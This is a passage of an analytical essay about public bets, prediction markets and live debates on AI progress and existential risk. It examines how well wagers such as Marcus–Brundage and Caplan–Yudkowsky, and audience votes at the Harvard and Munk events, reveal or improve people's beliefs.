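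Other forecasters were far less confident than Brundage. Soon after the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance. Yet the site's users gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting mathematical proofs. They seem to have had more doubts about the bet's deadline and the number of tasks it required than about AI's ability to do the easier tasks.

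The bet is still open in late 2026, and the judges can take months to decide. They may also credit AI with a task that nobody has tried, if they think about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work would be enough.

The evidence on individual tasks is uneven. Google says its agents built an operating system, which suggests progress on code, but nobody outside the company can check it for bugs without the code. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Such a paper needn't contain a "paradigm-shifting" discovery, but a discovery of that kind looks less remote than it did in 2024.

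Litt's concerns had also led Marcus and Brundage to make the proof task easier. AI must convert all 20 out of 20 papers, but the papers should rely almost entirely on results that proof-checking libraries already contain. The books and screenplays may be the hardest to settle, since "Pulitzer-caliber" depends on the judges' taste.

### What the losers said

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had commented on the Olympiad bet, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu read a post claiming a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They thought this greatly overstated the danger. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen:

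- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of a set of competition-level coding problems at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains a single model with a billion dollars' worth of hardware, or with an enormous stated amount of computation.
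- A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably and at nearly human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Anyone could take the other side at even odds for the start of 2026, or risk $3 to win $1 for the start of 2030. The later bet made sense for someone who thought it more than 75% likely that at least two of these things would happen by then.

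Two people accepted. Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with fairly long timelines, and was surprised that so few people had wanted to take it. For instance, random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and he no longer thought a score of 80% would show much competence. So he lost partly because he chose the questions badly. But he had also moved to shorter timelines by then, and in January 2023 he was betting on rapid progress himself. It is less clear whether Besiroglu's wider views changed.

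Barnett then bet against the economist Bryan Caplan, whose perfect betting record The Guardian reported in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). ChatGPT had just got a D on one of Caplan's midterm exams. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. He bet $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan marks the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

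Within about three months, GPT-4 had taken the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, comfortably an A. Barnett also graded its answers in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and reached the same result, though he wasn't yet sure it was good enough to win him the bet. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He at first suspected that his answers were in GPT-4's training data, so he tried it on an exam for a new course with no past papers. It got the top mark, and he called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

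Caplan declined to concede because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. A few months later, he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. The deadline is more than two years away.

Losing the argument about exams did little to change Caplan's wider view of AI. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he bet $2,000 against another $500 from Barnett that world output would not rise 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. He expected shortages, regulation and other bottlenecks to prevent it. He also asked how output could "more than double in a year", which is far more than the bet requires. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still compared AI to electricity and the internet. He will pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, world output has reached four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it. Otherwise he wins $1,000.

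These positions are compatible because an AI can pass exams without transforming the economy, as a reader of Caplan's first post pointed out. But Caplan had justified the exam bet by a general rule that new technologies disappoint, and GPT-4 was a serious counterexample. He now treats the software as an exception, but expects its effect on the economy to disappoint.

Michael Vassar, who once ran the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, bet that an AI would not win Olympiad gold by 2026, and he appears to have lost in July 2025. His opponent had wanted sceptics to state their expectations early, because people who never do so can't notice when they were wrong. It is unclear whether Vassar changed his mind about anything beyond the medal. Some people who discussed the bet had said beforehand that they expected AI to become excellent at mathematics but remain bad at most other things,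 so the result gave them no reason to reconsider.

Litt seems to have gone further. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would do everything better than people, even smelling flowers. Be Giant reports that he has since conceded his bet and changed his mind, though his change of mind about mathematics may not extend to those broader predictions.

### Offers without takers

In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Musk would win if AI passed at least three of five tests. Four of these, on films, novels, code and proofs, are also in Marcus's bet with Brundage, and the fifth was working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*,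 Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should either accept or admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches".

Two years later Musk guessed AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, after an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Few people would say such an AI existed at the end of 2025, so Marcus would probably have won.

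Musk's silence in 2022 is weak evidence about what he believed. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, so he had little to gain by winning, and accepting would have given his critics publicity. He may also have thought their tests were wrong. His silence does show that he was unwilling to tie his prediction to a test they could check.

Barnett and Besiroglu's offer shows that a shortage of takers doesn't mean the people proposing a bet are right. Only two people took the bet, even though it was bad for the people offering it. Some of the others declined for reasons other than agreeing with Barnett. One critic thought the post's 30% was reasonable but saw no contradiction in refusing a bet that required a much higher probability of a different outcome. Other readers thought that a dangerous AI might be brilliant at software but unable to wash dishes. Another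 calculated that risking $3,000 to win $1,000 would return 33% over almost eight years, less than they expected from an index fund.

People can also refuse a bet because they disagree about timing. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered a bet to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer wrote that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously only when people could show him the effects now. He proposed 17 conditions for a normal economy over the next three years, such as no occupational category losing half its jobs, and would win only if all of them held.

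In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. That is high for a bet with 17 conditions, since each would have to be about 97% likely if they were independent. But Kling rejected deBoer's scepticism and expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years. Someone who shares Kling's forecast can believe that AI will transform the economy and still have good reason to refuse the bet at even odds.

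### Paying in advance for the end of the world

Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so a pessimist who bets on it in the ordinary way can only lose. The optimist can solve this by paying at the start, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human goals has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

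Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after a disaster that killed nearly everyone. He would also win, but be unable to collect, if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

The economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage after the world ended either. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates, after subtracting inflation, would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

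The interest rate and the probability of catastrophe together determine when the deal is worthwhile. Suppose the pessimist gets $1 now and must repay $R$ dollars, adjusted for inflation, after $T$ years. Let $p$ be the pessimist's probability of catastrophe by then, and $r$ the yearly return on savings after inflation. The pessimist needs $R/(1+r)^T$ dollars today to cover the repayment, but will have to make it only with probability $1-p$. So the pessimist gains if

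$$(1-p)\frac{R}{(1+r)^T}<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{(1+r)^T}{R}$$

An optimist who can earn the same return gains if their own probability is below this threshold.

In 2026, Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who took $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. The table shows the probability of the catastrophe at which each pessimist would break even, treating Colbourn's bet as lasting four years.

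| Return on savings after inflation | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The bet is financially attractive only to a pessimist who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 3% above inflation, he should prefer the bank whatever he thinks of AI, because he would get the same $100 now, owe less in 2030, and still owe nothing if the world ended. Colbourn agreed to pay about 19% a year above inflation, which is expensive credit, so he probably also wanted to make a public point.

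Yudkowsky warned readers not to take his bet with Caplan as a strong statement of belief. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" to save the world.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. Even if Caplan thought catastrophe was impossible and could earn only 2% elsewhere, he would lose on average if Yudkowsky had more than a 35% chance of defaulting. One of Caplan's readers, Ted Sanders, thought the main uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how strongly he believed in the danger.

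In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) claims that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against someone almost certain of doom by a particular year. But someone who puts the risk at 30% still expects a 70% chance of living with the debt, and banks don't lend large sums without security. Many pessimists also think they can help prevent the catastrophe, and would rather work on that than spend money enjoying themselves.

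Yudkowsky had made a different bet in 2008, when a reader paid him $10. He will owe the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. This bet is closer to the real dispute, because the reader doesn't win just because AI is slow to arrive. But if nobody ever builds such an AI, the reader loses the $10.

### Whether betting disciplines talk

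The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit, and Robin Hanson has long argued for betting on scientific disputes because people who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to be honest and careful. Suppose Ana claims to be 90% sure of something but is really only 50% sure. Ben offers her a bet in which she wins $100 if she is right and pays $400 if she is wrong. If she were 90% sure, she would expect to gain $50. Because she is only 50% sure, she expects to lose $150 and has a reason to back down.

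Caplan has written an oath in which bettors promise to bet on their words, refine them or take them back. In the version on Metaculus, they also admit a 3% probability that something in the oath is wrong.

Barnett and Besiroglu's offer did have this effect. The writer whose post had provoked them retracted the post and praised their bet as an example of constructive discussion. But the retracted post may have been closer to the truth about the speed of progress than their bet was. Betting made the claims more precise, but not necessarily more accurate.

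A reader of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky objected that people who bet trivial sums on the most important questions of the day haven't shown that they are sincere. Some recent stakes are much larger. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

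The bettors worked out the main terms on X in about two days, and few debates about explosive growth become this precise so quickly. The 15% growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count toward it. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. If the result is close to 15%, they will wait for a later official estimate.

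The larger stakes still don't show exactly what the bettors think. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 20%, so all three of them could consider it unlikely. Nobody has set money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

Publicity makes the odds harder to interpret. A reader of an earlier post by Caplan (2016) argued that betting against Caplan has a value beyond the money, much as casino gamblers pay for entertainment. This could apply to Brundage too. Someone who agreed with the early Metaculus forecast of 17% should have been willing to let him risk $2,000 to win nearly $10,000. He risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so money can't have been his only motive, and Marcus and Brundage say they wanted to contribute to public discussion. A person with that aim might accept the bet even if he put his chance of winning below the break-even 91%. The bet is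 still useful as a dated public prediction. Sumner accepted this defence of the Yudkowsky bet, but thought that without the public debate it was just a loan.

Long bets can also tie up money that would otherwise earn a return. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace their long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Caplan and Barnett solved this more simply in their growth bet, where the loser pays the later value of shares bought in 2023. If AI makes everyone rich, $2,000 might be trivial in 2043, but shares that were worth $2,000 in 2023 probably won't be.

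Differences in wealth are harder to correct for. Suppose two people both give an 80% chance to at least two of Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones by 2030. By that estimate, risking $3,000 to win $1,000 would gain each of them $200 on average. Under the Kelly betting rule, someone with $500,000 should accept the bet, but someone with $5,000 should refuse it, because a loss would take more than half of their money. A smaller stake would solve this, but it would also matter less to the richer person.

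People can also build an impressive betting record by choosing their opponents well. When Caplan had won 20 bets, Sumner wrote on Econlib that he would have expected him to win about 16 of them, because Caplan usually took the more reasonable side and sometimes bet against people predicting something unusual. Sumner still found the record impressive, but it is better evidence of Caplan's judgement of other people's claims than of his ability to forecast an unfamiliar technology.

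Bettors tend to choose questions that are easy to judge, even if those questions say little about the main dispute. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against $25,000 on there being none. (This isn't Gary Marcus.) They found a crash hard to define, and settled on needing two of three results:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
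- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

By August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was at least 25 times the bet's threshold. One commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* thought Remmelt's side would lose even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics for the rest of the year. Another comment in the discussion still called a crash fairly likely. Investors could lose a great deal of money while the companies' revenue stayed far above the bet's thresholds, so the bet would miss much of what people mean by a crash.

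The question about US economic growth is easy to judge and closely tied to what the bettors disagree about, but they may have to wait until 2034 for an answer. Barnett, by contrast, learned a good deal within a year from milestones he came to regard as poor.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan, complained that the end of a bet turns into a judgement on the bettors' relative status. In the comments on another post by Caplan (2016), one reader thought this sounded like sour grapes. Another noted that Cowen had claimed only that his chance of being right was better than 9%. Someone who bets at such odds should usually expect to lose, so one loss is little reason for embarrassment.

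### What prediction markets add

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. They don't need to find an opponent or attract an audience, and they can sell before the deadline if they want their money back. The price moves as people trade, so it gives a running estimate that combines many people's views, unlike the fixed odds of a private bet. In the play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, for example, traders at one point gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version.

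Long delays can still distort prices. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most 76 cents for a contract certain to pay a dollar in seven years, unless the market paid interest. Trading on extinction works no better than betting on it, because a contract that pays only after everyone is dead is worthless.

Prediction markets also depend on the wording of their contracts. A reader of Kling's blog described a Polymarket contract on a US government shutdown that would be settled by whether a federal website reported that government offices had closed. When funding ran out for just one department, the reader expected the website not to report a shutdown. Moll and MacAskill could add a clause when they noticed a problem with their terms, but it is much harder to get thousands of traders with money on both sides to agree to a change.

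## What public debate does to audiences and speakers

A bet about AI can take years to settle, but the organisers of a public debate can announce a winner the same evening. They usually ask the audience to vote before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. This vote measures persuasion but does not show whether the audience's beliefs about AI improved, which is much harder to determine.

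### One speaker at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for about 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the opinions of 89 people, about half of those present, who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

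The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to impede them. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Taking the midpoint of each range, the mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 chose the same range twice. The movement depended heavily on how much they said they already knew:

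| Had heard or read about the risk | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and, going by the totals, also moved up.)

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. It compares the hypothesis that best fits the data with one in which people who move are equally likely to go up or down. Of the 35 who moved, 29 went up, so the ratio is

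$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}}\approx 3{,}734$$

That makes chance a very poor explanation, even considering that they chose the winning hypothesis after seeing the data. But the ratio would be the same whether people changed position because of a good argument, a charming speaker or a wish to fit in.

By the same calculation, the experts' answers are weak evidence. Two of the ten experts moved, both downwards, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1. That result is about as surprising as tossing two tails in a row. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. That might be true, but they rightly call the result tentative.

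### Which part of the evening worked

The Harvard study, like the Institute's eight-week project, had no control group. News could explain much of the change in the Institute's project, but hardly any news arrives during an hour in a lecture hall, so the event almost certainly caused most of the Harvard shift. A control group would have shown which part of the event caused it. People who spent the hour reading the same arguments at home might have moved just as far, or they might have moved less without a sympathetic crowd around them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens humanity may also feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

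The audience was sympathetic. Before the talk, 57% of the respondents put the risk at 40% or more, and 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question without the assumption that companies would go unimpeded. The Argument (2026) found in a poll of 3,008 American voters that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are plainly unusual. A sceptical audience might have reacted quite differently.

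The surveys have two less obvious problems. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average shift among the rest would look too large. The organisers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known very little, which would create some of the pattern in the table.

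Soares was the only advocate on the stage, and he also co-wrote the study. He and Kestin are open about most of its limits, and he couldn't see how any individual voted, but it would be better if someone with no stake in the result had chosen the questions and interpreted the answers. Kestin collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, and put them to Soares. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be able to interpret what people want better than earlier kinds of AI could. But a moderator's job is to ask the question and let the guest answer. A committed opponent would have raised a second objection and had time to make their own case.

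So the Harvard result shows that people moved towards the only case anyone made to them at length. Nobody knows the right figure, so we can't tell whether this improved their beliefs. If it is above 53.7%, the midpoint between the old mean and the new one, the average moved closer to the truth. If it is nearer the researchers' median of 5%, the audience started much too high and the talk moved them even further from the truth.

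The audience's confidence doesn't help to decide this. On a five-point scale, people's average confidence in their answers rose by 0.3, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. People whose estimates of the risk rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares treat this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs, and it may well be, but hearing one side of a dispute presented well would also make people feel surer.

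There is good experimental evidence that a debater can be persuasive without being right. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued against either another person or GPT-4, on a side chosen at random. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponents, including their age and politics, the odds that they would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. GPT-4 argued for some propositions in one debate and against them in another, so its success can hardly have depended on being right.

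### Two against two in Toronto

Unlike the Harvard event, the Munk Debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, had two committed speakers on each side. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then a closing statement after about 40 minutes of open discussion.

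Before the debate, the audience backed the motion 67% to 33%, and 92% said the debate might change their minds, which the moderator called extraordinary. The voting system seems to have failed at the end (one audience member recalled that the page wouldn't load), and the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards.

Published accounts of the Munk debate on AI differ on how far the audience's vote shifted. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a three-point swing and names LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point gain for their side, and another account reports that support for the motion fell to 61%, which would be a six-point swing. In all three, LeCun and Mitchell's side gained, but a comfortable majority still supported the motion.

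Even the direction is uncertain, because it isn't clear how many people answered the email or who they were. If 500 people chosen at random from the audience had replied, chance alone could easily have shifted the result by two points. People who reply to an email after a debate aren't a random sample, and may be those with the strongest feelings or those who were annoyed by what they heard.

The organisers have misreported a result before. After a 2018 debate on populism, they announced that the audience had shifted towards Steve Bannon's position, then corrected the result to no change.

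### How to win by being equally persuasive

A few days after the AI debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net swing with the number of people who changed their minds. If 20 people switch to one side and 17 switch to the other, 37 have changed their minds, but the net swing is three.

The difference matters because a popular motion has more supporters to lose. Suppose a share $m$ of the audience starts out in favour, and each side persuades the same fraction $s$ of its opponents. Support for the motion then changes by

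$$(1-m)s-ms=-(2m-1)s$$

With 67% of the audience in favour at the start, support would have fallen by three points if each side had won over only about 9% of the people who disagreed with it ($s$ ≈ 9%). LeCun and Mitchell would then have won the debate even though Tegmark and Bengio had persuaded the same share of their opponents. About 9% of the audience would have changed their minds, three times the reported figure.

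Tegmark and Bengio could have been the more persuasive pair. If they had converted 12% of the audience members who opposed the motion and lost 10.5% of those who supported it, support would still have fallen by about three points.

The less persuasive side can win a debate that is scored by the change in each side's support. *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 debates held by Intelligence Squared US, an American series now called Open to Debate, which since 2012 has tracked how individual audience members switched. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favour of the motion, 25% against and 18% undecided. The speakers for the motion converted 44% of their opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the speakers against it converted 26% and 33%. Yet support for the motion fell by one point and opposition rose by ten, so the series declared the speakers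 against it the winners. About a quarter of the audience had switched sides.

Only six of the 88 debates had a different winner when the analysis counted the share of listeners each side converted. The usual rule seems to work reasonably well when the two sides start out fairly level, but badly when they don't. In seven debates, at least 60% of the audience favoured the motion at the start, and the speakers against it won six. Seven is a tiny sample, and debates in which most people opposed the motion at the start showed no such trend. Still, a motion that starts with 67% support is in the range where, on this evidence, its supporters usually lose.

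Scoring by the share of opponents converted is also biased. A side with few opponents can convert a large share of them by persuading a handful of people, and the side that started with at least half the votes nearly always won under this rule. Neither rule cleanly measures which case was better.

### What audiences do with two sides

These debates follow the Oxford style. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes four parts: opening remarks, a panel discussion, audience questions and closing remarks. Both sides get equal chances to speak, which helps an unpopular view more, because such a view rarely gets half the time elsewhere.

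In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, the political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) examined 119 Intelligence Squared debates held since 2006. Leaving out the undecided votes, he found that support shifted towards the winning side by 10.3 points on average. He took this as a sign that audiences change their minds quite a bit. But the winner is by definition the side that gained more, so some shift towards the winner would appear even if people had filled in their second ballot carelessly. The average therefore doesn't show how much of the movement came from the arguments.

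His comparison between subjects is more useful, because the same problem affects all of them. The median shift was 15.3 points in debates on science and technology and 7.6 in debates on politics. Positions that started out popular also tended to lose support, most of all on science and technology. Drutman suggests that audiences know least about these subjects and can't rely on their party's position.

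One debate in the series was on the motion that people shouldn't trust the promise of AI, though it wasn't about extinction. According to Vice, support rose from 30% to 59%, while opposition fell from 41% to 30% and the undecided share fell from 29% to 11%. By Drutman's method, support rose about 24 points, from 42% of decided votes to 66%. People watching online could also vote, so some who voted at the end may not have voted at the start.

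The worried side gained support at Harvard, and the sceptical side gained in both the older debate and the Munk Debate in Toronto. The sceptics doubted AI's benefits in the older debate and its dangers in Toronto, but both times they started with less support than their opponents. These results don't necessarily show that audiences are easily moved on AI.

A vote on a motion also hides what people came to believe. In Toronto, LeCun accepted that AI would probably surpass people one day and argued that engineers would keep it under control. Mitchell thought it would remain well below human level for a long time. Listeners persuaded by LeCun would vote the same way as those persuaded by Mitchell, despite having very different AI timelines. The motion didn't specify a probability either, so a listener who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could reasonably have voted either way. Kestin and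 Soares' question was much better in this respect, because it called for a number and included a stated assumption.

A debate may also improve people's understanding in ways their votes don't show. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded the American series, told Drutman that people who had voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable.

### Why it is hard to concede on stage

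Organisers invite speakers to represent a side, and conceding any point may lose that side votes. In a two-against-two debate, it may also embarrass the speaker's partner. So a speaker's refusal to concede, like a refusal to bet, is weak evidence of what they privately think.

Arguing for a position may make people hold it more firmly. Salvi and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with a proposition before telling them which side they would argue, then asked again after the debate. In three of the four conditions, people tended to end up closer to the side they had argued. The exception was when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal information about them. The participants hadn't chosen their side, argued for only about ten minutes, and had no audience or reputation to protect. Someone who has defended a view for years under their own name has more reasons to hold on to it,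 although they have also had more time to find its flaws.

Older experiments looked at commitment more directly. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had people judge the lengths of lines while the rest of the group gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answer gave in to the group less often. Commitment helped here because the group was wrong, but it would presumably also have made people more likely to stick with a mistake.

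Philip Tetlock, who worked on both of the Institute's projects, studied accountability in the 1980s, the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. He and his colleagues found that people thought more flexibly and self-critically when they didn't know their audience's opinion and hadn't yet taken a position. When they knew the audience's opinion, they tended to shift their views towards it. When they had already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it.

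None of these experiments involved AI forecasters, who know far more about their subject and have often thought about how to avoid such mistakes. But speakers at a public debate have nearly always taken a position already, and Tetlock found that this is when accountability does least to encourage careful thinking. So the best time to tell forecasters that they will have to explain themselves in public is before they settle on a number.

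Speakers can feel pressure to stick to their earlier statements even without a live audience. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano had only written a number in a public thread, but his wish to stay consistent still influenced him when he revised it.

The same number let everyone see that he had been wrong. Exposing mistakes like this is the main benefit of arguing in public. A recording or transcript stops people from quietly improving their old predictions, and it lets someone who wasn't there check them years later. The record is more useful when speakers give specific dates than when they say "a long time", which nobody can check. In Toronto, Bengio reportedly said that AI smarter than people could arrive in 5 to 20 years, which readers can start to check in 2028.

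Admitting a change of mind in public isn't always embarrassing. Bengio told the Toronto audience that he had thought such AI was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and this admission probably made him more convincing. Cotra said midway through a published dialogue that she had given up the view Kokotajlo was disputing. But Bengio was responding to new AI systems, and Cotra had changed her mind some time earlier. Speakers much more rarely concede a point that their opponent has just made.

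Fear of embarrassment can't fully explain this. The Institute's 2023 report refers to its participants by pseudonyms, so they could have changed their forecasts without being publicly identified, yet most changed them very little.

### A test that could tell persuasion from learning

A better experiment would recruit people without telling them the subject, so that those already worried about AI aren't overrepresented. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would watch a debate between committed advocates, the second would read the same arguments from both sides, and the third would spend the hour on something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the effect of the whole event, and comparing the first with the second would measure what the live performance adds to the arguments.

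Several different pairs of advocates would have to take part. With only one pair, nobody could tell whether an audience changed its mind because the case was strong or because the speaker was persuasive.

The groups would need to be fairly large. Judging by the published figures, the changes at Harvard had a standard deviation of roughly 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need in each group about

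$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 13^2}{3^2}\approx 294$$

people. That is more than three times the whole matched sample at Harvard. It isn't an unreasonable number for an online experiment, since Salvi and colleagues recruited 900, but it would fill a large lecture hall several times over.

Everyone in the study should answer the same questions before the debate, right after it, and a month or two later. If the groups' answers have become similar again by then, the debate had little lasting effect. The researchers would have to follow up with people who don't reply, because those who do may not represent the whole group, a problem illustrated by the Munk Debate's email vote.

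The organisers would also need some questions whose answers will become known. As well as the chance of an existential catastrophe, people could forecast what AI will do over the next year, such as whether any system will complete a stated task by a stated date. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who moves from 50% to 60% cuts their error from 0.25 to 0.16 if the event happens and raises it to 0.36 if it doesn't. Averaged over a few dozen questions, these scores would show whether people who watched a debate had moved in the right direction more often than people who read the arguments or did neither. The organisers should choose the questions before the speakers prepare, and should avoid any whose answers the speakers could tell the audience.

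More accurate forecasts for next year would be only weak evidence of more accurate beliefs about extinction, because the 2023 project found that people could agree about the near future and still disagree about the risk of extinction. But if a debate raised an audience's estimate of that risk and made its checkable forecasts worse, that would be a good reason to distrust the new estimate.

The same experiment could include the speakers. Each would give a private forecast before and after the debate, and the researchers would tell a randomly chosen group in advance that their second forecasts would be published. If that group changed their forecasts less than the other speakers did, the difference would directly measure how much the expectation of publicity keeps speakers from changing their forecasts. With only four speakers in a debate, the researchers would need a great many debates to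 detect a difference.
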